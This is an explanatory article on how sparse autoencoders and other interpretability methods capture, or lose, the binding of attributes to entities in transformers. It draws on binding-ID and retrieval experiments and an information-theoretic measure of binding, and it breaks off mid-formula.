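# Sparse autoencoder features and the binding of attributes to entities

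## Features, sparse autoencoders and the binding problem

A language model that has processed the text "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London." can usually answer where Alice lives. To do this, it needs information about who lives in which city, not just which names and cities appeared, since "Alice lives in London. Bob lives in Paris." contains the same names and cities. This information about which attribute belongs to which entity is usually called binding.

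Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, using their internal activations as well as their behaviour. One of its standard tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that describes the first network's internal state as a short list of active features. If a text says that Alice lives in Paris, the list might include "Paris", "a woman's name" and "where someone lives", but it has no obvious place for the fact that Alice and Paris go together. How much this matters depends on where the model stores the pairing and what the autoencoder does to it.

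### How a transformer moves information between words

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies a position in the sequence. If every word and full stop counts as one token, "Alice" is at position 1, "Paris" at 4, "Bob" at 6 and "London" at 9. The model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, at every position, and this vector changes from layer to layer. The vector at a given position and layer is called an activation.

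*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, expresses the activation after a given layer as the token's initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it. This running sum is called the residual stream.

Each layer adds the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) and the output of attention. The MLP applies the same nonlinear function to every position separately. Attention is the only part of the standard design that moves information between positions, and in models that generate text, it moves information only from earlier positions to later ones. The activation at "Paris" can therefore contain something about Alice, but the activation at "Alice" can't contain anything about Paris, because "Paris" comes later.

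An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. At position *i*, each head does the following:

1. It multiplies the activation x_i by a learned matrix, which gives a query. It multiplies the activation x_j at each position *j* up to *i* by two other learned matrices, which gives a key and a value for that position.
2. It takes the inner product of the query with each key and divides by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. The result is the query-key score of the two positions.
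3. It turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, so that a higher score means a larger weight.
4. It adds up the values in proportion to their weights, multiplies the sum by a fourth learned matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at position *i*.

The query and key matrices only ever act together, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) merges them into a single matrix M for each head:

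score(i, j) = x_iᵀ M x_j / √d

Written this way, the score is a sum of products, each multiplying one entry of the first activation by one entry of the second.

Suppose the text continues "Alice lives in the city of". The model can predict "Paris" if an attention head at the last position gives position 4 a higher score than position 9. Both positions hold a city, so the city names alone don't determine which should score higher. The higher score must depend on other information, such as information about Alice that an earlier layer copied into the activation at "Paris".

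### Features and superposition

A single neuron, one entry in a layer's list of numbers, is often a poor unit for interpreting a vector, even though it is the obvious one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Researchers therefore look for directions in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis holds that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature vectors:

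x ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Each vᵢ is a unit vector whose direction represents a property of the input, and the weight aᵢ is the strength of that property. At the full stop after "London", the sum might include separate vectors for Paris, London and the end of a sentence. If the directions are close to perpendicular, the inner product of x with vᵢ is roughly aᵢ, so each feature is easy to read out.

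The strong version of the hypothesis is that every concept has its own direction, and the weaker version is that some do. Barez and colleagues find support for the weaker version. Simple linear classifiers can read many properties from activations, and adding a single direction to an activation can change a model's behaviour in the expected way. They also list many counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces, and treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

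A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that models store more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This causes interference between features. If the vectors for "Paris" and "violin" have an inner product of 0.1, an activation that contains only "Paris" at strength 1 will also show "violin" at strength 0.1. These errors stay small as long as few features are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks. When features were often active, the networks gave each of the most important ones its own dimension and dropped the others. As the features became sparser, meaning less often active, the networks stored more of them than there were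 dimensions.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. It predicts neurons that respond to unrelated things, but such neurons can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, in which the network's prediction error is lower if the neuron fires for two of the features (about 0.7) than if it fires for one (about 0.8). The neuron ends up responding to two features even though the example involves no crowding of directions.

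### The sparse autoencoder

If activations really are sparse sums of many feature vectors, it should be possible to recover the vectors from a large sample of activations. This is the classical problem of dictionary learning, and a sparse autoencoder is a fast approximate method for it. It has two parts:

encoder: z = ReLU(Wx + b)

decoder: x′ = Dz + c

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix W, adds a vector b, and applies ReLU, which sets every negative result to zero. The output z, called the code, is a list with one number for each unit of the autoencoder. These units are called latents. The decoder produces the reconstruction x′ by adding a constant vector c to a weighted sum of the columns of D, one column per latent. The columns of D form the dictionary. The error term, x − x′, is the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses.

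Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the following loss small, averaged over a large number of activations:

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … )

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total size of the latent values, and the constant λ sets the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number doesn't change when a latent value changes slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The autoencoder could also lower the penalty without making its latents sparser, by shrinking all their values and lengthening the dictionary vectors to compensate. Designers prevent this by fixing the vectors' length at one or including the length in the penalty.

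The penalty also pushes latent values down even where the feature is clearly present, which matters for any information a model stores in the strength of a feature. The TopK variant, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoids this by dropping the penalty. Instead, it keeps the k largest latent values for each activation and sets the rest to zero. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of sparse autoencoders for the open model Llama-3.1-8B, uses TopK with reconstruction error as the only loss. Typical values of k run from 32 to 150, according to Barez and colleagues.

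In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The largest had about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 were active at a given token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Up to about a third of the variance is therefore left in the error term, which a list of active latents does not describe.

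Two facts about this design matter for binding. First, the encoder computes each latent as a weighted sum of the activation's entries followed by a threshold, and the decoder only adds up the latents' contributions, so neither step multiplies one latent by another. Second, the loss rewards reconstructing the activation accurately from few latents, regardless of what those latents mean. During training, the autoencoder has no access to the text or to how the model later uses the activation.

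Researchers label latents after training the autoencoder. They collect the passages on which a latent is most active, and a person or another language model writes a short description of what the passages have in common. Templeton and colleagues labelled one latent "Golden Gate Bridge" in this way. They then had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, score from 0 to 3 how well the description fitted the passages. They also changed the values of latents by hand to see whether the output of the model being studied changed to match the descriptions.

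Many papers call latents "features", which assumes a match between the two that may not exist. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their latents. A latent can also have gaps in its coverage. In one case they describe, a latent for words that start with S does not activate on "short" because a more specific latent for that word has absorbed part of its direction.

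Experiments on binding also often use linear probes and patching. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a given property from activations, such as whether the text places Alice in Paris. Patching replaces part of an activation with the value it took on a different input, to see whether the model's output changes. A successful probe shows that a classifier can find the information in the activations, but patching is a better test of whether the model uses it.

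### The binding problem

The binding problem comes from the study of perception. Separate populations of neurons in the visual cortex respond to particular colours, orientations and motions. A red square and a blue circle would activate the populations for red, blue, square and circle, and so would a blue square and a red circle. Yet people effortlessly see which colour goes with which shape, and the binding problem is to explain how. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces proposed explanations back to work by Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade in 1980 and Christoph von der Malsburg in 1981, considers the question still largely open, and introduces a formal measure of binding in bits.

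The binding problem is harder when objects share features. Huang and colleagues give the example of a scene with a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Its features are red, blue, square and circle. Adding a blue square leaves this list unchanged, although the scene now contains another object.

Artificial vision systems do get this wrong. In an experiment by Campbell and colleagues (2025), which Huang and colleagues cite, a vision-language model described the objects in a picture less accurately as more groups of objects shared features. In another, by Zhang and colleagues (2024), a model had to describe one cell of a Raven matrix, a grid of shapes from intelligence tests. It reported "a triangle with an X inside", which combined shapes from two neighbouring cells. Such errors became much rarer when the experimenters cut the grid into separate images, which suggests that the model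 could recognise the shapes but had trouble keeping them apart.

In a related argument from 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn claimed that neural networks are intrinsically limited in their ability to express complex, directed relations, as Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) recount in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. A relation is directed if swapping its two sides changes the meaning, as when "a duck perched on a capybara" becomes "a capybara perched on a duck". Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper drew many replies. One common kind proposes a specific mechanism by which a network could combine two vectors and preserve which was which. If any such mechanism works, the limitation isn't intrinsic.

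Wattenberg and Viégas take up the problem as one for interpretability. The linear representation hypothesis, they argue, treats an activation as a "bag of features", a collection with no order or other structure. Addition explains why. If an activation were simply the sum of the vectors for everything in the text, the two versions of the Alice and Bob example would produce the same activation:

(v_Alice + v_Paris) + (v_Bob + v_London) = (v_Alice + v_London) + (v_Bob + v_Paris)

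No autoencoder could distinguish the two texts using that vector alone. A model that answers correctly in both cases must therefore hold the pairing somewhere other than in this sum, perhaps in extra vectors that mark which attribute belongs to which entity, or perhaps in how the activations at different positions relate to each other. Wattenberg and Viégas draw a comparison with computer programs, most of which use data structures far more intricate than sets, and note that code that treats memory as just a set of bits or bytes is notoriously hard to read.

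Their claim is more about the description than about the model. Every entry in a catalogue of feature vectors could be accurate, and the catalogue could still leave out the relations. They credit Bricken and colleagues, among others, with raising similar issues earlier. Their paper surveys mechanisms by which a network might store relations and works out how each would affect a search for features. One prediction is that a single concept would turn up as several separate "echo" features. The paper reports no experiments of its own, and they call their arguments conjectural and often idealised.

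## What a list of active features leaves out

If every name and every city has one feature vector, both versions of the Alice and Bob text add up to the same vector. But adding vectors doesn't always lose the pairing. If the model had one vector for "Alice in Paris" and another for "Bob in London", their sum would generally differ from the sum of the vectors for "Alice in London" and "Bob in Paris".

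Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found sums of this kind in CLIP, which turns an image or a caption into a single vector, with similar vectors for matching images and captions. They estimated a vector for each object, such as a red cube, by averaging CLIP's vectors for scenes that contain it. Sums of two object vectors accounted for at least 90% of the variance in CLIP's vectors for two-object captions, and for 75% to 84% in three sets of images. They could also edit a scene's vector by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's, and the edited scene could then be decoded with linear probes with at least 0.94 accuracy. The object vectors were themselves roughly sums of a colour vector and a shape vector. This sum can't be exact, because exact sums would cancel as they do for Alice and Bob.

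A list of features can preserve pairings if it has an entry for every combination, but for 1,000 people and 1,000 cities, that requires a million entries. A list with separate entries for people and cities needs only 2,000, and we can calculate exactly how much information it leaves out.

### Counting the missing bits

Huang and colleagues start from a fixed set of features and a fixed set of possible objects, where each object is a combination of features. The feature code F has a 1 for each feature that is present and a 0 for each that is absent. The object code O does the same for objects. Their examples are images, but the definitions also work for text if an "object" is a person living in a city:

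| Text | F (Alice, Bob, Paris, London) | O (Alice–Paris, Alice–London, Bob–Paris, Bob–London) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London. | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Alice lives in London. Bob lives in Paris. | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

Anyone who knows O can work out F, but not the other way round.

The entropy H(O) is the uncertainty about O in bits, which is log₂ k if there are k equally likely possibilities. Let Z be any representation of the text, such as an activation or a sparse autoencoder's code. Huang and colleagues define the binding information in Z as the amount by which knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about O:

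I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

Some of this reduction can come from features alone. If Z shows that an image contains nothing red, it rules out every red object without any information about how colours and shapes go together. The conditional form removes this part:

I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

The equation holds because O determines F, so Z's information about O is the same as its information about O and F together. That total is Z's information about F plus what Z adds about O once F is known.

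In the Alice and Bob example, H(O) is 1 bit if both pairings are equally likely. F is the same for both, so a representation that consists only of F is missing that entire bit of binding information. With n people in n different cities and all n! pairings equally likely, a perfect list of names and cities leaves log₂(n!) bits unresolved. That is about 2.6 bits for three people, 6.9 for five and 21.8 for ten.

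The figure is lower if some pairings are more likely than others. If Alice is the one in Paris in 90% of the texts, the missing information is about 0.47 bits, and someone who saw only the list of features could guess the pairing correctly nine times out of ten. An experiment on binding therefore has to make the pairings equally common, because otherwise a good score may come only from such guesses.

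*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) proves a corresponding result for systems such as CLIP that compare one image vector with one caption vector. If the caption vector depends only on which objects and attributes the caption mentions, then "a red car and a blue dog" and "a blue car and a red dog" get the same vector. The system's choice between the two captions for a given image is then no better than chance, however good its image vectors are.

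### What later processing can recover

The data processing inequality is a basic result of information theory. If a second representation Z′ depends on the text only through Z, then

I(O; Z′) ≤ I(O; Z)

Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for the successive layers of a network. It also applies to a sparse autoencoder, because its code depends on the text only through the activation. If two texts produce the same code, no decoder given only that code can tell them apart, however large it is or however long it trains.

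The activation at a single position can gain information without violating the inequality. The activation at "Paris" can contain more about Alice after a layer than before it, because attention brings in information from other positions. The inequality rules out such a gain only for the activations at all positions taken together, because no information enters them from elsewhere. It also doesn't limit an interpreter who has the text as well as the code. If a passage says that Alice lives in Paris, a language model that describes latents by reading passages may include that pairing in its description even though the code lacks it.

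Mutual information also ignores how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans even if nobody can read them. The paper proposes measuring information relative to a restricted family of predictors, and by that measure, decrypting the messages creates usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, since the processing only makes existing information more usable. A sparse autoencoder might likewise make a pairing easier to read than it was in the activation, if the code keeps the pairing.

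Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that, under standard conditions on architecture and training, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last position. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same activation. In principle, the last activation therefore contains the entire prompt, including every pairing in it. A claim that a language model has "lost" a pairing at that position can only mean that a particular method of reading the activation fails to extract it.

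### Where the pairing gets lost

If a list of active latents doesn't show who lives where, the model may not have stored the pairing in a readable form. Vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token, provide an example. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to tell from the activations of two patches whether the patches belong to the same object. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The best probe reached 90.2% on DINOv2-Large, a model trained to give similar representations to altered views of the same image, but only 76.3% on MAE, a model trained to fill in hidden patches.

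The preprint *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) also reports that this signal is close to chance in MAE. In DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, the signal is present but weakens with distance. When two patches belonged to the same object, the probe gave this an average probability of 0.69 for close neighbours but 0.44 for patches more than fifteen apart. Grouping the parts of an object isn't quite the same as matching attributes to entities, but in both cases a better dictionary is unlikely to help if the activations barely contain the relation.

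The pairing may also be spread over several positions, and merging their codes can lose it. Suppose the code at "Alice" contains latents for "Alice" and "first person mentioned", and the code at "Paris" contains latents for "Paris" and "belongs to the first person". The codes at "Bob" and "London" contain the corresponding latents for the second person. The pairing can be read from these codes if they are kept separate by position, but merging them into one list for the whole text gives the same eight latents even if Alice and Bob swap cities. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to describe whole documents, for example how the answers of different language models differ in tone. Any such description has to combine codes from many positions, which does little harm to a comparison of tone but can lose the information needed to tell who did what.

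Even at a single position, the sparse autoencoder may leave the pairing in the error term. Suppose that the two versions of the text differ only in a component of length ε, perpendicular to the rest of the activation, and that the dictionary contains a latent with exactly this direction. If the latent has value a, the component contributes the following to the loss:

(ε − a)² + λa

The loss is smallest at a = ε − λ/2, or at a = 0 if ε is below λ/2. A weak component therefore goes into the error term even if the dictionary has a perfect match for it. A TopK autoencoder also drops the component if k other latents have larger values. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds a related problem in a theoretical model of superposition. Features that overlap more with others are recovered with smaller values, and some are missing from the code.

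Sparsity also means that different activations can have the same code. If an activation has 4,096 entries and its code has 50 active latents, there are at least 4,046 independent directions in which a small change to the activation alters none of the 50 active values. As long as the change doesn't switch on another latent, the code and the reconstruction stay the same, and the whole change ends up in the error term. So even if the language model gives every prompt a different activation, the autoencoder may give two prompts the same code.

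Finally, the code may contain information about which attribute belongs to which entity, but a researcher may lose it when interpreting the code. Recording only which latents are active discards any information in their values. Labels can also omit the pairing. If a latent is active for Paris only when Paris belongs to the first person mentioned, a researcher who looks at the passages that activate it most strongly may still label it "Paris".

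CLIP's vectors can contain most of the information about which attribute belongs to which object, even when CLIP's way of comparing image and caption vectors fails to use it. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested whether CLIP could choose between a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. Its accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.56 on three datasets, about chance. They then trained linear probes to predict the colour of a given object from CLIP's vectors, and tested them on colour–object pairs that were not in the training data. In computer-generated scenes with two simple shapes, the probes reached an accuracy of 0.96 on image vectors and 1.00 on caption vectors. Multiplying the caption vectors by a single learned matrix raised CLIP's own accuracy on these scenes to 0.95.

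Koishigarina and colleagues give the chance level for their probes as 0.12, since there are eight colours, but someone who knew only which two colours were in the scene could score about 0.5. As a control, they trained encoders to report which attributes were present without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders still reached 0.66 for images and 0.85 for captions. CLIP's score is well above the control for images, but the difference is smaller for captions.

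Lo's paper offers an explanation for why CLIP's training doesn't fix the mismatch. The training contrasts each correct caption with wrong ones, and a wrong caption drawn at random almost never has the same words in a different order. Lo proves that scoring captions as unordered sets of words increases the training loss by at most (p + q) log 2, plus a term that is tiny if captions with different words are easy to tell apart. Here p is the share of wrong captions that are deliberate swaps, and q is the chance that a random one happens to contain the same words. Both are close to zero for captions collected from the web.

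### Binding information in vision transformers

Huang and colleagues used their definitions to compare how much binding information DINOv2-Large holds in its summary token and in its full set of patch tokens. The model has one patch token for each patch of the image, and many systems use the summary token's activation as a description of the whole image.

The images showed coloured shapes. Eight colours and eight shapes gave 64 possible objects. For each image, the experimenters randomly picked six colours and six shapes, then 18 of the 36 possible combinations, so that every chosen colour and shape appeared. They placed the 18 objects at random without overlap. Once the colours and shapes are fixed, 8,058,525,440 sets of objects remain possible, which is about 32.9 bits of uncertainty. The choice of colours and shapes adds 7.0 bits in the test set, for a total H(O) of 39.9 bits. Even a perfect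 list of features would therefore resolve less than a fifth of the uncertainty.

To estimate H(O | Z), they trained one probe per object to predict whether that object is present, given the representation and the correct answers for all earlier objects in a fixed order. On average, the probes' summed prediction loss is at least H(O | Z), so H(O) minus this loss is a lower-bound estimate of the binding information. The training and test images used different sets of colours and shapes, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorisation.

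For the summary token, they compared linear probes with quadratic probes, which use a weighted sum of products of two activation entries, and with a four-layer neural network. For the patch tokens, they used an attention probe, which computes a weighted average of the patches for each object and applies a quadratic probe to the result. The percentages below are shares of H(O) and of H(O | F), the uncertainty about O that remains once the features F are known.

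| Representation and probe | Binding information | Beyond features |
|---|---|---|
| Summary token, linear | 5.7 bits (14.3%) | 0.3 bits (0.8%) |
| Summary token, quadratic | 17.9 bits (44.9%) | 12.5 bits (37.9%) |
| Summary token, neural network | 19.4 bits (48.5%) | 13.9 bits (42.4%) |
| All patch tokens, attention | 36.8 bits (92.2%) | 31.0 bits (94.1%) |

The linear probe found almost nothing beyond what the features already imply. Linear probes have succeeded on CLIP, but with scenes of two objects, whereas these have 18. The accuracy of Koishigarina and colleagues' image probes fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6 as they added objects. The probe's result is relevant to sparse autoencoders because each latent is a linear readout with a threshold. It doesn't show that a whole code would do equally badly, since a reader can combine many latents.

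The neural network had about 46 times as many parameters as the quadratic probe but recovered only 1.5 more bits of information. Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the binding information in the summary token is quadratic. They also tested a more restricted quadratic probe. In this probe, all red objects share one set of weights for red, all squares share one set for square, and the score for a red square is the inner product of the two resulting vectors. The restriction lost only 2.4 bits, so the probe's results indicate that much of the information behaves like a product of a colour part and a shape part.

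The claim that the summary token holds less than half of the binding information depends on the neural network recovering nearly as much of that information as any probe could. The network's small gain over the quadratic probe supports this but doesn't prove it. The difference in binding between the summary token and the patch tokens is more striking, because both carry the features almost equally well. The best probes made 91.2% fewer errors about colours and shapes than always guessing the more common answer when applied to the summary token, and 91.6% fewer when applied to the patch tokens. A test of only which colours and shapes were present would have shown practically no difference between them.

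Further experiments used the summary token joined to the average of all patch tokens. On a version of the coloured-shapes task with seven colours and seven shapes, this combination contained 41.8% of the binding information beyond features for DINOv2-Large. On photographs, it contained between 40% and 47%, depending on the model and the attributes. These datasets differ from the one in the main experiment, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they fit the idea that averaging over positions loses pairings. In scenes of three-dimensional shapes, the share rose from 45.0% to 58.7% as the camera moved higher and the objects hid less of each other.

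### What carries over to language models

The definitions and the data processing inequality apply unchanged to language models, but the percentages don't, because Huang and colleagues tested only vision transformers and no sparse autoencoders. They also note that their probes don't show whether the model uses the information.

A language model that generates text has no direct counterpart to the summary token. It predicts the next token at each position, and it doesn't have to retrieve Alice's city from an earlier position until a prediction depends on it. Its training also rewards keeping pairings more than CLIP's does, because a text that states where Alice lives may well refer to it again, and a model that confuses the cities will then predict worse.

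A text encoder can learn to pack a sentence into a single vector, but one trained for another objective may not do it well. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, trained a decoder to rebuild captions from the vectors of CLIP and similar models. The decoder did worse on captions that combined more objects, attributes and relations.

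Several studies have found that language models encode which attribute belongs to which entity in information shared between positions, such as binding IDs or the order in which entities appear. According to the review in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), this order information forms at the tokens that name the entities and later moves to the last position, where the model uses it to retrieve the attribute. The attribute itself need not be readable at the entity's position. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that probes recovered little information about an object's colour from the token naming its shape in text-only language models, and consistently more in versions of the same models also trained on images. A sparse autoencoder applied to that token in a text-only model might therefore reconstruct the activation almost perfectly and still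 have no latent for the object's colour.

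## How language models store which attribute belongs to which entity

A model could connect "Alice" with "Paris" by adding matching labels to the activations at both words. A feature analysis would then have to find the labels at both positions and show that the model matches them. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found evidence for such labels, which they call binding IDs.

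### Binding IDs

In Feng and Steinhardt's main task, a text describes two people who live in the capitals of two countries, such as Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model has to name the city where one of them lives. The people are the entities and the countries are the attributes. Most experiments used LLaMA-30B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters.

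Their hypothesis is that each activation is a sum of a content part and a binding ID:

activation at entity e in pair k = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

activation at attribute a in pair k = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The content part f_E(e) depends only on the person, and f_A(a) depends only on the country. The IDs b_E(k) and b_A(k) depend only on the pair. The two ID vectors don't have to be identical, as long as the model matches them. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the attribute whose ID matches Bob's.

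Feng and Steinhardt first tested whether the content of one activation could change without disturbing the pairing. They replaced the activations at "France" at every layer with those at the first country in a text about other people, leaving the rest of the context unchanged. The model then gave a high probability to the new country's capital when asked about Alice, and its answers about Bob stayed the same. When they replaced the activations at both Alice and her country, the model answered correctly for the new person, but its predictions for Alice were roughly uniform.

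The ID could still have been the token's position in the text. LLaMA adds position information inside its attention layers, so Feng and Steinhardt could change where an activation appeared to be without changing the activation itself. Gradually swapping the positions of the two names made almost no difference. Moving the countries made the model more likely to answer with whichever one appeared later, regardless of who the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a general bias towards later positions and correct for it when they measure accuracy.

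In the most direct test, the researchers changed only the IDs. They subtracted the activations at the first country from those at the second and averaged the result over 500 samples, so that differences between particular countries cancelled out. With the pairs numbered from zero, this average estimates b_A(1) − b_A(0). Adding this vector at the first country and subtracting it at the second should swap their IDs, and the same method works for the names. The table shows how often the model's answers still agreed with the original text.

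| Change to the activations | Asked about first person | Asked about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' IDs | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors of the same length, at both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Swapping either set of IDs made the model give the other person's city almost every time. Swapping both restored the original answers, so the interventions weren't simply damaging the activations. The swaps also affected a version of the task that required further reasoning, in which the question listed the colour each city's resident likes and LLaMA-65B had to name a person's favourite colour. Its accuracy fell from 0.73 and 0.79 for the two people to between 0.24 and 0.28 after either swap, and returned to 0.71 and 0.77 after both.

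### The binding subspace

Feng and Steinhardt found that new vectors can also serve as IDs. A researcher therefore can't hope to list the IDs as a fixed set, with one vector for the first pair, one for the second and so on. They gave both pairs in a text the same ID, which reduced accuracy to chance, and then added a new vector to each pair to tell them apart. Each new vector was a combination of two ID differences estimated from texts with three pairs. In LLaMA-13B, accuracy stayed near 50% when the two new vectors were close together but was consistently high when they were far apart. Combinations with negative coefficients also worked.

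Valid IDs therefore seem to fill a continuous subspace, in which the model confuses nearby points. No particular direction has to stand for "second pair", so IDs are hard to represent with a dictionary of fixed vectors. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that attention heads compare the IDs, since a query-key score can act as a measure of distance. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) has since identified binding subspaces in queries and keys.

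Language models appear to use the same subspace for many kinds of text. In texts with three people and countries, the experimenters erased the IDs and added back differences estimated from another task. Accuracy was 0.87 with IDs from sentences of the form "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively", compared with 0.88 with the task's own IDs. It was 0.80 with IDs from texts about favourite foods, 0.71 with IDs from texts about coloured shapes, and 0.31, about chance, with random vectors.

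Multiple-choice questions were an exception. The prompt assigned letters to the options, for example "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", before showing a film review to classify. Feng and Steinhardt used Tulu-13B, an instruction-tuned model, because LLaMA-30B couldn't do the task. They copied the activations at the end of the word "Negative" and at the space after it from a prompt with the letters swapped. This almost completely switched the model's answers. If the model had been using binding IDs, the answers should have stayed the same, because the word and its place in the list were the same in both prompts. The activations must have contained the letter itself, or something equivalent. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding.

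Swapping binding IDs worked better in larger LLaMA and Pythia models, but small networks can learn them too. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences of two entity–attribute pairs followed by one of the entities, whose attribute the network had to produce. The tokens were arbitrary and each sequence used a new pairing, so memorising which tokens go together didn't help. Intervening on the binding IDs flipped the answer in 100% of trials, both in a transformer and in an MLP that had no attention and received the whole sequence at once. The rate fell to 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens, and to 44% when each token appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute. Abstract IDs seem to develop when the training data are too varied for shortcuts based on particular tokens.

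### Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

In a text with two pairs, an ID might only mark whether a pair comes first or second. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, therefore call it an ordering ID. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this idea on lists of up to 20 groups of entities and found that order alone explained the models' answers poorly. They propose that models combine three ways of finding an answer.

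Suppose the question is "Where does Bob live?" In positional retrieval, the model determines that Bob is in the second pair and retrieves that pair's city. "Positional" refers to the order of the pairs, so this is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that token positions hardly matter. In lexical retrieval, the model uses the name itself to retrieve the city whose activation contains "Bob".

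Lexical retrieval can't answer "Who lives in London?", because "Bob" comes before "London" in the text and its activation can't contain the city. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models instead use a mechanism they call reflexive retrieval, which relies on a pointer that originates at "Bob" and leads back to it. Attention copies this pointer forward to "London". When London appears in the question, attention carries the pointer to the last position, where the model uses it to find "Bob" in the text.

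In ordinary text, all three lead to the same answer. To separate them, the experimenters patched the activation at the last position with one from a different text, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. Their texts concerned things like people's instruments or the contents of boxes, but the design is easy to follow with cities:

- The first text pairs Alice with Paris, Bob with London, Carol with Rome and Dan with Oslo, and asks where Dan lives.
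- The second text pairs Bob with Paris, Alice with Rome, Carol with London and Dan with Oslo, and asks where Alice lives.

After patching from the second text into the first, the answer depends on which information the model uses:

| Information in the patched activation | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| "Second pair" (positional) | London |
| "Alice" (lexical) | Paris |
| A pointer to "Rome" (reflexive) | Rome |
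| Nothing that affects retrieval | Oslo |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran this test on nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two of the tasks, and two of the models on all ten. The pattern was similar across models and tasks. With 20 groups, positional retrieval determined the answer if the patched activation indicated a group near the beginning or end of the list. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, so the model still tracked the position approximately.

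For groups in the middle of the list, the models relied mainly on lexical and reflexive retrieval. They used mostly reflexive retrieval when the answer came first in its group, as "Bob" does in "Bob lives in London", and mostly lexical retrieval when it came last. A list of only two pairs has no middle, which may be why order alone could explain the results of earlier experiments on short texts.

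The model's answer of "Rome" in the reflexive result could mean that the patched activation already contained the answer. To test this, the experimenters used a second text whose answer didn't appear anywhere in the first. Patching at the same layer no longer produced that answer, but patching one layer later did. Evidently, the activation at the earlier layer contained something the model could use only to find a word in the text.

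Blocking attention gave further evidence. For questions that rely on reflexive retrieval, the experimenters stopped the entity named in the question from attending to its earlier mention and the token after it. Accuracy fell to 6% when they did this in layers 8 to 12 of the small Gemma model. For questions that rely on lexical retrieval, accuracy was still 90% when they blocked the named entity's attention to every entity in the text, at every layer. These results make sense if a lexical search needs only the name in the question, whereas a reflexive search first has to collect the pointer.

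Gur-Arieh and colleagues also fitted a formula to the model's answers after patching. If the positional, lexical and reflexive information indicate groups p, l and r, the score for the answer from group i is

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

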